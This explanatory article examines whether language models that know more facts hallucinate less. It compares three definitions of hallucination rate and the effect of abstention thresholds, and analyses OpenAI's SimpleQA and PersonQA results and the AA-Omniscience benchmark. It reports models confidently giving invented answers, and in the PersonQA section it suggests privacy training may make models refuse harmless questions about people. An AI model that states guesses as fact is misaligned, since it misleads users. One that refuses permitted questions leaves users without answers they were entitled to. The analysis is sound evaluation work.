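# Do frontier models that know more facts hallucinate less often?

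## What it means to know more and to hallucinate less

A large language model is a program that generates text one small piece at a time, after training on an enormous amount of text. Many of the facts in that text leave a trace in the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so the model can answer many factual questions from memory. It also answers questions for which it has no such trace, and those answers tend to look just like the correct ones, with a specific name or date and no sign of doubt. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination.

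Frontier models, the most capable systems available at a given time, still hallucinate. Developers also sell smaller, cheaper "mini" models, which usually hold fewer facts. Whether a model that knows more also hallucinates less therefore affects which model to trust with a factual question. The answer depends a good deal on how we measure knowledge and hallucination.

This is simplest to study with closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory, without search, tools or documents. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a widely used set of such questions. One asks which Dutch player scored in open play against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is correct, and "Virgil van Dijk" is incorrect. An answer that names Weghorst but adds that van Dijk may have scored too is also incorrect,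 because contradicting the correct answer counts as an error even when hedged. "I don't know", or advice to look it up, counts as an abstention. Every response is graded as correct, incorrect or an abstention, and closed-book accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly.

Treating every wrong answer as a hallucination is a simplification. In *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) reserve the word for output that conflicts with the training data or the user's input. By their definition, if a model whose training ended in 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics, its answer is outdated but not a hallucination. For facts that don't change over time, wrong answers are mostly hallucinations by their definition too, but a model can also give a wrong answer by repeating an error in its training data.

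OpenAI has given reasons to think that knowing more could either reduce hallucination or increase it. In April 2025 it reported that its small o4-mini model had done worse than the larger o1 and o3 on questions about people. It called this result expected, since smaller models "have less world knowledge and tend to hallucinate more". A model that knows more facts has fewer gaps to fill with inventions. Five months later, OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post for general readers, made the opposite point: "It can be easier for a small model to know its limits." In the post's example, a model that knows no Māori can simply decline to answer a question in Māori, while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough.

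*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), the technical paper behind that post, gives an extreme example of the second thought. It describes a system, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, that answers a fixed list of questions and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. This system knows almost nothing but never hallucinates. A system can therefore avoid hallucinating either by knowing everything or by always recognizing what it doesn't know, and real models do neither. It is still an open question whether a model that learns more facts also gets better at recognizing the ones it lacks.

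### Three error rates

Suppose a test has N questions, of which a model answers C correctly, answers W wrongly and abstains on A. There are three natural ways to turn W into a rate:

- overall error rate = W / N
- error rate among attempts = W / (C + W)
- error rate among misses = W / (W + A)

All three are called the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's post uses the first, as does *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (2026), a study of methods for making models decline to answer. Bang and colleagues use the second. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) use the third in *AA-Omniscience*, a benchmark that covers models from many developers. They count partly correct answers among the misses, but not among the wrong answers. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, also divides by everything the system failed to get right.

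Someone who has just received an answer needs the error rate among attempts, which is the chance that the answer is false. The overall error rate is useful for estimating how many false statements a run of questions will produce. The error rate among misses is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than no answer, when it fails to get a question right, so it is closest to what people usually mean by a tendency to make things up.

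Three invented models, on the same 100 questions, show how much hangs on the choice.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Overall error rate | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | 70 | 25 | 5 | 25% | 26% | 83% |
| Birch | 40 | 18 | 42 | 18% | 31% | 30% |
| Cedar | 10 | 20 | 70 | 20% | 67% | 22% |

Alder knows the most and Cedar the least. The hallucination rate per attempt falls steadily as knowledge rises, while the rate per miss rises steadily. The overall rate puts Birch first and shows no pattern with knowledge. A researcher could calculate correctly from these nine counts and reach any of three conclusions, depending on which rate they used.

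The ranking of real models also depends on which questions are counted. In the SimpleQA results of Wei and colleagues, the small Claude 3 Haiku gave wrong answers to 19.6% of all questions and GPT-4o to 60.8%, so Haiku looks far safer. Among the questions each model attempted, Haiku looks worse, with about 79% wrong compared with 61% for GPT-4o, because it got so few right. Among the questions each model either got wrong or declined to answer, Haiku looks better again, with wrong answers to 21% compared with 98% for GPT-4o.

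### How accuracy gets into the rates

Write a for accuracy (C / N) and h for the error rate among misses. The misses make up a share 1 − a of all questions, and the model answers a share h of those wrongly, so the overall error rate is h(1 − a). Attempts consist of the correct answers plus the wrong ones, a + h(1 − a). Dividing one by the other gives the link:

error rate among attempts = h(1 − a) / (a + h(1 − a))

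If h stays at 50% while the model learns more facts, the model still invents an answer to half the questions it fails to get right. At 20% accuracy, it answers 20 of 100 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, so 67% of its 60 attempts are errors. At 60% accuracy, it answers 60 correctly and 20 wrongly, so 25% of its 80 attempts are errors. The overall rate, measured across all 100 questions, also falls from 40% to 20%, even though the model is as likely as before to invent an answer when it doesn't know the right one.

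Accuracy also puts a ceiling on both of these rates. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly can be wrong on at most 40% of them, and its error rate among attempts can't exceed 40% either, even if it answers everything. For a model with 20% accuracy, both ceilings are 80%. The error rate among misses has no such ceiling and can take any value from 0 to 100%, as long as there are misses. So when a study finds that more accurate models have a lower error rate among attempts, part of that result was guaranteed. Users still benefit from seeing fewer false answers, but the finding provides little evidence about whether models that know more facts are also better at recognizing what they don't know.

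By the same arithmetic, small models that keep answering have high error rates. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025), on whether longer reasoning helps with factual questions, calculates the overall error rate as the share of questions answered minus accuracy. The information a model holds limits its accuracy, and extra computation cannot raise that limit. If the limit is 15% and the model answers 90% of the questions, it must get at least 75% of all questions wrong. Only more knowledge or more abstention would lower that minimum.

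Two models that know equally much can hallucinate at very different rates if one abstains more often. *KGHaluBench* (2026) asked models to describe entities and sorted each response as matching the reference description, hallucinated or abstained. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models, both matched on 38.80% of entities, but Llama hallucinated on 30.00% and Gemma on 58.67%. Of the entities each model failed to match, Llama hallucinated on about 49% and Gemma on about 96%, and they abstained on the rest.

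### Awareness and threshold

A gap like the one between Llama and Gemma could come from a difference in knowledge-awareness, a model's ability to tell the questions it can answer correctly from those it cannot, or in the answering threshold, how confident the model must be before it answers. An error rate alone cannot show which. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a related distinction from psychology, in which answering a general-knowledge question is a Type 1 process and monitoring one's own answer is a Type 2 process.

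How confident a model must be before it answers depends partly on incentives. Kalai and colleagues propose telling a model to answer only if it is more than t confident, then giving one point for a correct answer, zero for an abstention, and a penalty of t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is p − (1 − p)t/(1 − t), which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. At t = 0 there is no penalty for errors and the score is plain accuracy, under which a model that always guesses beats an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty. Most tests don't specify a threshold. The instructions in AA-Omniscience, for instance, state only that admitting ignorance is better than a wrong answer, so each model applies its own threshold.

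Another invented model shows the effect of the threshold alone. It has a best guess for each of 100 questions, with 90% confidence in twenty of the guesses, 70% in the next twenty, then 50%, 30% and 10%. Its confidence is accurate, so its guesses are right on 18, 14, 10, 6 and 2 questions in the five groups. The table changes only the minimum confidence the model needs to answer.

| Answers from a confidence of | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
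|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (always) | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% | 100% |
| 30% | 48 | 32 | 20 | 40% | 62% |
| 50% | 42 | 18 | 40 | 30% | 31% |
| 70% | 32 | 8 | 60 | 20% | 12% |
| 90% | 18 | 2 | 80 | 10% | 2% |

Every row describes the same model, which knows the same facts throughout. From the top row to the bottom, its measured accuracy falls from 50% to 18%, and its error rate among misses falls from 100% to 2%. A developer could cause this shift by changing an instruction or training the model to be more careful, without teaching it any new facts.

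A measure of awareness should give the same value in every row, and the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. Here the 50 correct and 50 wrong best guesses form 2,500 pairs. The correct guess has higher confidence in 1,880 pairs and ties in 340, so the AUROC is 0.82. A value of 1 would mean that some confidence threshold separates right from wrong perfectly, and 0.5 would mean that confidence is no better than chance at telling them apart.

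Calibration is different from awareness in general, although people often use the word for both. Under the definition in OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024), a calibrated model is right 75% of the time when it states 75% confidence. Researchers can measure confidence by asking the model for a percentage, asking the same question a hundred times and counting how often it gives the same answer, or reading the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer.

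A model can be perfectly calibrated even if its confidence doesn't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) describes a hypothetical model that reports 90% confidence on every answer and is right 90% of the time. Its AUROC is 0.5, so no confidence threshold can help it choose which questions to abstain from. A second hypothetical model reports 95% confidence when it is right and 60% when it is wrong, with 80% accuracy overall. It is overconfident on average but far more useful, because its confidence is lower on the answers it gets wrong. If training raises all of a model's confidence scores without changing their order, its AUROC stays the same, but more of its answers clear the threshold and it produces more wrong answers.

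Cacioli measured this in four open models of seven to nine billion parameters, using 5,000 trivia questions and taking the average log-probability of the words in each answer as the confidence. Gemma-2-9B was the most accurate, at 62.7%, but had the lowest AUROC, 0.760. The base version of Llama-3-8B had the highest AUROC, 0.847, despite being the least accurate, at 47.8%. In the more confident half of each model's answers, Gemma was right on 80.1% and the instruction-trained Llama-3-8B on 82.8%, although Llama was about four points less accurate than Gemma across all the questions.

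The first versions of the paper ranked the four models in exactly opposite order on accuracy and on how informative their confidence was. Cacioli has since withdrawn that claim because the automatic scorer had been rejecting correct answers that came inside longer sentences, which hurt the wordiest model most. On corrected labels, the rank correlation between accuracy and the informativeness of confidence is −0.80 on the trivia questions and zero on a second question set. With only four models of nearly the same size, neither figure is strong evidence of what happens as models grow. The safer reading is that accuracy was a poor guide to awareness in this group.

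### Lucky guesses and different misses

Accuracy is supposed to measure knowledge, but it also changes with the threshold, as the top and bottom rows of the threshold table show. A model that guesses gets some answers right by luck. If it knows a share k of the answers, guesses on a share g of the rest, and each guess is right with probability s, its measured accuracy is k + gs(1 − k). For birthdays, s is 1 in 365, so luck hardly matters. When each question has ten likely answers, a model that knows 40% of the answers and guesses at the rest scores 46%. With two likely answers, it scores 70%.

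Abstaining, by contrast, can make a model seem to know less than it does. A cautious model declines some questions it would have answered correctly, which lowers its accuracy as if it had never learned the facts. The tie between Llama and Gemma in *KGHaluBench* may be an example. Llama abstained on about 31% of entities and Gemma on under 3%, so Llama could know more than its score shows.

These effects complicate any comparison across models. A lower threshold for answering raises both measured accuracy and the error rate among misses. If models know equally much but differ in caution, the less cautious ones will appear both to know more and to hallucinate more. A positive correlation between accuracy and that error rate could therefore come from differences in threshold alone.

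The other distortion comes from the questions themselves. The error rate among misses covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly, which in the table of invented models means 30 questions for Alder and 90 for Cedar. The two sets differ, and they are probably not equally tempting to guess at. For example, a model might answer 20 questions correctly and 40 wrongly, abstain on 40, and then learn the answers to 40 of the questions it missed. If it used to abstain on all 40, it ends with 60 correct and 40 wrong, and its error rate among misses rises from 50% to 100%. If it used to get all 40 wrong, the rate drops to zero, even though the model's habits could be exactly the same in both cases.

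It is hard to say in advance which of these is closer to the truth. A model with broad knowledge may fail mainly on near misses, where it has the right person and period but the wrong year. Such errors are difficult for the model to detect, as in the Māori argument. It may equally fail on facts so obscure that it has no candidate answer, which makes abstaining easy. Cacioli raised near misses as a caveat to the inverse ranking. The caveat became unnecessary once most of that effect disappeared, but models may still fail in this way.

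One remedy is to compare two models only on questions that both get wrong or decline. Another is to ask about things that do not exist, which are unknown to every model. Bang and colleagues do this with made-up animals, plants, medicines and brands. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* tested 57 models on 200 invented species names and told them that they could reply "NA" for an unknown species. OpenAI's very small gpt-5-nano recognised 99.5% of the names as unknown and the full gpt-5 recognised 97.5%, a gap of about four names. Llama-3.2-3B, also very small, recognised only 8%, so very small models can do well or badly on this test. But an invented name is an easy kind of unknown. When a model has never learned a real scientist's birthday, the question still comes with plenty of familiar context, which makes the model more likely to guess.

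Forcing models to answer every question would clear up much of this. For the zero threshold, Kalai and colleagues suggest telling the model to make its best guess even if it is unsure, as in an exam. A tester can ask the same questions twice, once with that instruction and once with abstention allowed. Accuracy in the forced run doesn't depend on a model's threshold for answering, so cautious and reckless models can be compared fairly. *Do I Really Know?* (2026) points out that a tester can count correct and wrong answers directly from a reference list, but not abstentions on questions the model could have answered. Comparing the two runs reveals those abstentions. If Birch were forced to answer the 42 questions it skipped and got 15 right, its accuracy would be 55% instead of 40%, and more than a third of its abstentions would have been unnecessary.

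The forced run also gives a confidence for every question, while a test that allows abstention covers only the questions the model answered. AUROC on the forced run therefore includes the doubtful cases, which matter most. But the forced run also includes every guess, and some guesses will be right by luck. Asking each question several times and counting a fact as known only when the model keeps giving the right answer would remove much of that luck.

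## OpenAI's large and mini models on SimpleQA and PersonQA

OpenAI has tested its large and mini models on the same factual questions without web access, and has published enough detail to calculate all three error rates. The results date from October 2024 to August 2025. OpenAI has released newer models since then, but these results cover two mini models with almost equal accuracy and very different error rates.

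### How OpenAI built the tests

OpenAI collected SimpleQA's 4,326 questions to be hard for its own models. The question writers saw four answers from OpenAI models to each draft, and Wei and colleagues let them keep a question only if at least one answer was wrong. For most of the collection, all four answers came from versions of GPT-4. Later, one came from an older model, GPT-3.5, which made the questions slightly easier. A second person also had to reach the writer's answer independently. After a third person answered a sample of 1,000 questions, the team estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for example because reputable sources disagree on when Richard Nixon retired from the US Naval Reserve.

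This procedure selected questions that an OpenAI model had answered wrongly rather than declined to answer. SimpleQA therefore probably contains more questions that lead these models to guess than an ordinary set would, and the error rates below are likely to be higher than in everyday use. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) also reports incorrect reference answers, an uneven mix of topics and near-duplicate questions in SimpleQA, and reduces the set to 1,000 cleaner questions. Those flaws are a reason to ignore gaps of two or three points between models, but some of the gaps below are closer to fifty points.

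PersonQA is much harder to assess. OpenAI describes it as a set of questions and publicly available facts about people, and uses it in its system cards, the safety documents it publishes alongside new models. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) could find no further details about it. In the early cards, OpenAI also doesn't specify what it divided by to get the "hallucination rate". OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) defines it by whether the model answered incorrectly, which makes it the overall error rate. The calculations below assume the earlier cards used the same definition.

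### The first SimpleQA results

In 2024 OpenAI compared two ordinary chat models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with two reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Reasoning models write out many intermediate steps before they answer. The last two columns of this table are calculated from Wei and colleagues' results.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
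|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6% | 90.5% | 0.9% | 91% | 99% |
| o1-mini | 8.1% | 63.4% | 28.5% | 89% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 38.2% | 60.8% | 1.0% | 61% | 98% |
| o1-preview | 42.7% | 48.1% | 9.2% | 53% | 84% |

Both mini models answered far fewer questions correctly than their larger counterparts, and about as many as each other. But o1-mini abstained on more than a quarter of the questions and GPT-4o-mini on almost none, so o1-mini gave 27 fewer wrong answers per hundred questions. Nearly nine in ten of the answers it did give were still wrong, a slightly smaller share than GPT-4o-mini's, because it got only eight questions per hundred right.

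OpenAI suggested that the o1 models might be using their reasoning to recognize when they didn't know an answer. But o1-preview, the larger model, abstained less often than o1-mini, even as a share of the questions it didn't answer correctly. Wei and colleagues also found o1-preview better calibrated, but this evidently didn't make it abstain more often. The reasoning explanation also fits poorly with OpenAI's next models, o3 and o4-mini, which reason too but almost never abstained on SimpleQA.

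### PersonQA and OpenAI's explanations

The o3-mini figures below come from that model's system card, published in January (OpenAI, 2025). The other three come from the system card for o3 and o4-mini, published in April (OpenAI, 2025). Abstentions are calculated by subtracting correct and wrong answers from the total.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
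|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 21.7% | 14.8% | 63.5% | 41% | 19% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% | 57% | 75% |
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% | 25% | 30% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% | 36% | 80% |

If the published rate were the error rate among attempts, the last column would change, but the four models would stay in the same order.

OpenAI's explanation for o4-mini was that smaller models know less and tend to hallucinate more. That fits o4-mini's overall error rate of 48%, compared with 33% for o3 and 16% for o1. But it doesn't fit o3-mini, which has both the lowest accuracy and the lowest overall error rate in the table. o1-mini was even less accurate, with 19.6% correct, and its error rate of 27.4% was also lower than o3's. The error rate among attempts fits OpenAI's explanation better, because both mini models in the table do worse than both large ones. o3-mini declined nearly two-thirds of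 the questions, yet 41% of the answers it gave were wrong.

o3-mini wasn't cautious everywhere. Futurism, a technology news site, reported from a chart OpenAI released with GPT-4.5 that o3-mini hallucinated on 80.3% of SimpleQA questions. If that is a share of all questions, o3-mini abstained on at most a fifth of them, compared with almost two-thirds on PersonQA. Other models show the same contrast. In the April results, o1 abstained on 37% of PersonQA and 9% of SimpleQA, and o4-mini on 16% and 1%. Part of this may have nothing to do with uncertainty. OpenAI also trains its models to refuse some requests for personal data, and such training could make them reluctant to answer harmless questions about people. OpenAI hasn't published a test of that possibility, but it makes o3-mini's low error rate weaker evidence that the model recognized what it didn't know.

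OpenAI explained the gap between o1 and o3 differently, suggesting that o3 "tends to make more claims overall" and so produces more correct claims as well as more false ones. The PersonQA results are consistent with this. Per hundred questions, o3 attempted 29 more than o1, and gave 12 more correct answers and 17 more wrong ones. About 41% of the net additional answers were correct, compared with about 75% of o1's answers. A lower confidence threshold for answering would produce this pattern, because the added answers would be those the model was least sure of. But OpenAI didn't explain why training made o3 more willing to answer, and said that more research was needed.

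The size of the effect also depends on which version of o1 OpenAI tested. In the GPT-4.5 system card of February 2025, OpenAI (2025) gave o1 an accuracy of 55% and a hallucination rate of 20%, both higher than in April. Compared with that version, o3 gave 17 more answers per hundred questions but only four more correct ones. The hallucination rate of o4-mini on PersonQA also changed, falling from 48% to 36.1% in the gpt-oss card of August, while its accuracy stayed at about 36%. OpenAI warns that it tests the latest versions of its live models, so figures can differ from those at launch, but it doesn't explain this 12-point fall. Modest differences between cards therefore deserve little weight.

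GPT-4.5 is the best support for the idea that knowledge reduces hallucination. OpenAI called it its "largest and most knowledgeable model yet", and on PersonQA it answered 78% of questions correctly and 19% wrongly, compared with 28% and 52% for GPT-4o. (The o3-mini card labels the same GPT-4o results "GPT 4o-mini", apparently by mistake.) But when GPT-4.5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer about 86% of the time, compared with about 73% for GPT-4o. Its lower error rate therefore came entirely from answering more questions correctly. GPT-4.5 also answered more than three times as many questions correctly as o3-mini, but its overall error rate was about four points higher.

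### Equal accuracy and a third of the errors

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) contains a more useful comparison. It lists gpt-5-thinking as the successor to o3, gpt-5-thinking-mini as the successor to o4-mini, and gpt-5-thinking-nano as an even smaller model. The table below shows their scores on SimpleQA without web access. The "wrong" column is OpenAI's hallucination rate, and the last three columns are calculated.

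| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 55% | 40% | 5% | 42% | 89% |
| o3 | 54% | 46% | 0% | 46% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 76% | 99% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 54% | 33% |
| gpt-5-thinking-nano | 11% | 31% | 58% | 74% | 35% |

The two mini models differ by two percentage points in accuracy and by 49 in wrong answers. Kalai and colleagues used this pair to show that ranking models by accuracy alone is misleading, since it would put o4-mini ahead despite its much higher rate of wrong answers.

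gpt-5-thinking-mini seems to have been more likely to abstain when its answer would have been wrong. If o4-mini had withheld 51 of its 99 answers at random, it would have lost about 12 of its 24 correct answers, and its accuracy would have fallen to about 12%. gpt-5-thinking-mini abstained that often and still answered 22% of the questions correctly. Random abstention would explain this only if the model could have answered about 46% of all the questions correctly, nearly twice o4-mini's score, which is hard to believe of a mini model.

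o4-mini may also have had this ability. Its confidence might have separated right answers from wrong ones equally well, but with a threshold so low that it gave nearly every guess. OpenAI's figures can't settle this, because they include neither a confidence for each answer nor a run in which the newer model had to answer every question. They show that a mini model can have a much lower overall error rate without knowing more facts. OpenAI attributes the change to "significant improvement in abstention behavior".

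The nano model shows the effect of having less knowledge when the tendency to guess barely changes. It answered half as many questions correctly as the mini model. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, it gave wrong answers to 35%, close to the mini model's 33%. Its overall error rate was only five points higher than the mini model's, but its error rate among attempted questions was twenty points higher, at 74%, almost the same as o4-mini's.

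Another very small OpenAI model from the same month, gpt-oss-20b, answered nearly every SimpleQA question it didn't know instead of declining. It was correct on 6.7% of the questions and wrong on 91.4%. The larger gpt-oss-120b was correct on 16.8% and wrong on 78.2%. Both are open models, which means that OpenAI published their parameters for anyone to run. OpenAI attributed their errors to limited knowledge, as it had for o4-mini. But gpt-5-thinking-nano was wrong on only 31% of the questions, even though its accuracy of 11% falls between those of the two gpt-oss models. Limited knowledge may have made errors possible for all three models, but it can't explain such a large difference in their error rates.

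Among the newest models in the table, the largest also seemed the least likely to abstain. Of the questions it didn't answer correctly, gpt-5-thinking gave a wrong answer to 89% and abstained on the rest, while gpt-5-thinking-mini gave a wrong answer to 33%. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. It may have trained the smaller models to be more careful, or a larger share of the questions the larger model missed may have had a convincing wrong answer.

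For someone choosing between the two models, the mini model's lower overall error rate is less of an advantage than it seems. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses p points, gpt-5-thinking scores 55 − 40p over a hundred questions and gpt-5-thinking-mini scores 22 − 26p. The mini model scores higher only when p is above about 2.4, where both scores are well below zero and declining every question would be better. The mini model's score is positive only when p is below about 0.85, and gpt-5-thinking's when p is below about 1.4. So on questions this hard, whenever either model does better than declining every question, the larger model scores higher. This assumes that the user can't discard doubtful answers.

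### Longer answers

Wei and colleagues left open whether SimpleQA results carry over to longer text. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) offers some evidence. OpenAI used questions from two public tests. LongFact asks for detailed answers about broad concepts or particular objects (including people and places), and FActScore asks for biographies of notable people. OpenAI had o3 extract the factual claims from each answer and then check them in groups of ten using web search, which the models under test did not have. The table gives the share of claims that o3 marked false.

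| Model | LongFact concepts | LongFact objects | FActScore biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.7% | 1.3% | 3.5% |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.0% | 2.8% | 7.3% |
| o3 | 5.2% | 6.8% | 23.5% |
| o4-mini | 3.0% | 8.9% | 38.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.7% | 1.1% | 6.7% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1.1% | 1.8% | 10.9% |

Developers buy the "thinking" models in the previous table under the names GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. On biographies, every smaller model made a larger share of false claims than its larger counterpart, as one would expect if small models lack the less common facts about a person's life. The gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini is slight, though, and disappears in the system card, where OpenAI reports 3.7% for both models and 7.8% for nano. On broad concepts, where most of the facts are probably common knowledge, size made no consistent difference, and o4-mini did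 better than o3.

The model's generation matters more than its size here. The share of false claims in GPT-5 nano's biographies was less than a third of o3's, although GPT-5 nano answered about a fifth as many SimpleQA questions correctly. GPT-5 and o3 had almost the same SimpleQA accuracy, 55% and 54%, but o3's share of false claims in biographies was about eight times as high. Accuracy on short questions therefore predicted poorly which model would write the more reliable biography.

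One reason is that a model writing a biography can choose what to include. A model asked for an exact date must give it or abstain, but in a biography it can leave out the date and write about the person's career. The share of false claims resembles the error rate among attempts, and a model can lower it by making fewer or safer claims. OpenAI's table doesn't show how many claims each model made or how much each left out, so GPT-5 nano's biographies could be reliable partly because they contain little detail. Using o3 to mark the answers, including its own, also carries some risk, since it may miss false claims that it judges plausible.

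*HalluHard* (2026), a later test from outside OpenAI, found much higher rates and a clearer effect of size. It tested models in multi-turn conversations about legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and coding. Without web search, the average hallucination rate was 85.1% for GPT-5 nano, 75.9% for GPT-5 mini, 71.8% for GPT-5 and 64.8% for GPT-5 with thinking turned on. GPT-5 mini's rate was about 11 points higher than GPT-5's on legal cases, but the two were level on medical guidelines, at around 93%.

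## Accuracy and hallucination across developers on AA-Omniscience

OpenAI's results cover only its own models, which it trained in similar ways. Testing whether knowledge and hallucination are related more generally requires giving models from many developers the same questions and instructions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, has done this since November 2025 with AA-Omniscience, which Jackson and colleagues built there.

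### How the benchmark works

At launch, AA-Omniscience had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six fields: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An agent running on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative publications, then revised or removed the bad ones. For example, it removed a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because the answer depended on the source and not on knowledge of Python.

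Jackson and colleagues tried each question on models from many developers to make sure the set was hard. SimpleQA checked its draft questions only against OpenAI models, so AA-Omniscience's selection should be fairer between companies. It isn't perfectly neutral, since models from the GPT-5 family may more easily follow questions that GPT-5 worded.

The models get no documents or tools. The prompt names the topic and instructs the model to give only the answer, or to make clear that it doesn't know, because that is better than a wrong answer. A second model then gives each response one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a statement that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

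Some of the grading rules affect which answers count as hallucinations. If a model responds that it doesn't know who proposed a certain thought experiment, but that it could have been either of two philosophers, the grader records an abstention. SimpleQA grades hedged answers more strictly. But if a model gives "1.5" as the version of a software library and the reference answer is "1.5.0", the grader marks it incorrect, so the hallucination rate includes some answers that most people would call incomplete.

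That rate is the error rate among misses. Artificial Analysis also reports accuracy and a combined score, the Omniscience Index:

index = 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

The index runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer subtracts as much as a correct one adds, so a model maximizes its expected score by answering whenever it is more than 50% confident, though this isn't in the prompt. A model that declined every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch. The model that declined most often still attempted 42% of the questions.

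The index equals accuracy minus the overall error rate, so subtracting the index from accuracy gives the share of all questions that a model answered incorrectly.

### What the first results showed

The table shows results for five models on the original version of the benchmark. Jackson and colleagues published the results for four of them. The figures for Gemini 3 Pro, which was released shortly after the benchmark launched, come from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*. The "wrong" column and the error rate among attempts are calculated from the other two columns.

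| Model | Correct | Wrong | Error rate among attempts | Error rate among misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53% | 41% | 44% | 88% |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39% | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Grok 4 | 39% | 39% | 50% | 64% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36% | 31% | 46% | 48% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16% | 22% | 58% | 26% |

GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5 gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Claude 4.1 Opus answered slightly fewer correctly than either, but had the highest index of the original 36 models, at 4.8, because it guessed less. Only two other models in that group scored above zero. Gemini 3 Pro later scored 13, entirely because of its accuracy. When it didn't answer correctly, it abstained or gave a partial answer only about one time in eight.

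Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest error rate among misses of any model at launch, at 26% in the paper (the announcement gives both 26% and 28%). Jackson and colleagues class it as a model with less knowledge and higher reliability, and suggest using such models where they can pass difficult questions to a search tool. That makes sense if "reliable" means unlikely to guess, but 58% of the answers Haiku did give were wrong, a larger share than for any other model in the table, including GPT-5.

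Accuracy and the error rate among misses both rise from the bottom of this table to the top. This is weak evidence of a general pattern, because people singled out these models for being unusual. Across the whole group, Jackson and colleagues concluded only that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a low hallucination rate.

The AA-Omniscience paper also examined model size, but only for open-weight models, whose developers publish the number of parameters. Accuracy clearly rose with size, but the hallucination rate did not consistently fall, and size alone was a poor predictor of the index. For instance, Llama 3.1 405B had a better index than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was 51%, low for the time. Two Nvidia models, with 9 and 49 billion parameters, also beat models of their own size and larger ones.

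The good index scores of small models are weaker evidence than they look. A model that knows little can get close to zero by abstaining, and at launch zero was a very good score. A model that answered 10% of questions correctly and 20% of the rest incorrectly would score −8. A model that answered 40% correctly and 80% of the rest incorrectly would get the same score, although it gave four times as many correct answers and more than twice as many wrong ones.

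General ability predicted hallucination rates no better than size did. MiniMax M2 and gpt-oss-120b did well on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of tests such as mathematics and coding, but had high hallucination rates. Llama 3.1 405B did poorly on the index but had a low hallucination rate. Evidently, training can improve a model's reasoning or coding without making it hallucinate less.

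### Why scores from different versions don't compare

Artificial Analysis has since changed both the grader and the questions. The original grader was a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which agreed with human graders more closely than the three other models tested. By the summer of 2026, a preview of Gemini 3 Flash had replaced it, and on August 6 Artificial Analysis (2026) switched to GPT-5.6 Luna. Most models' scores on the Intelligence Index changed by less than a point as a result. But that index combines many tests, and two others also got a new grader that day, so this is weak evidence of how much the hallucination rates changed.

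The larger change came in October 2026 with version 1.1, which cut the benchmark to 3,000 questions. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the company removed questions that had become so easy that they no longer separated the models, and most models score lower for this reason alone.

Removing easy questions can raise the error rate among attempts much more than the error rate among misses. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and 24 wrongly, and abstains on 16. Removing 50 of the questions it answered correctly lowers its accuracy from 60% to 20% and raises its error rate among attempts from 29% to 71%. Its error rate among misses stays at 60%, because none of the removed questions were misses. Real changes would be less extreme, as no model answered all of the removed questions correctly and some surely guessed at them. Still, a reader comparing rates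 between versions of the test could easily mistake a harder test for a less reliable model.

So Gemini 3 Pro's 53% accuracy on the original benchmark can't be compared with the 48% that Google's newer Gemini 4 Argon scored on version 1.1. All figures for real models from here on are from version 1.1.

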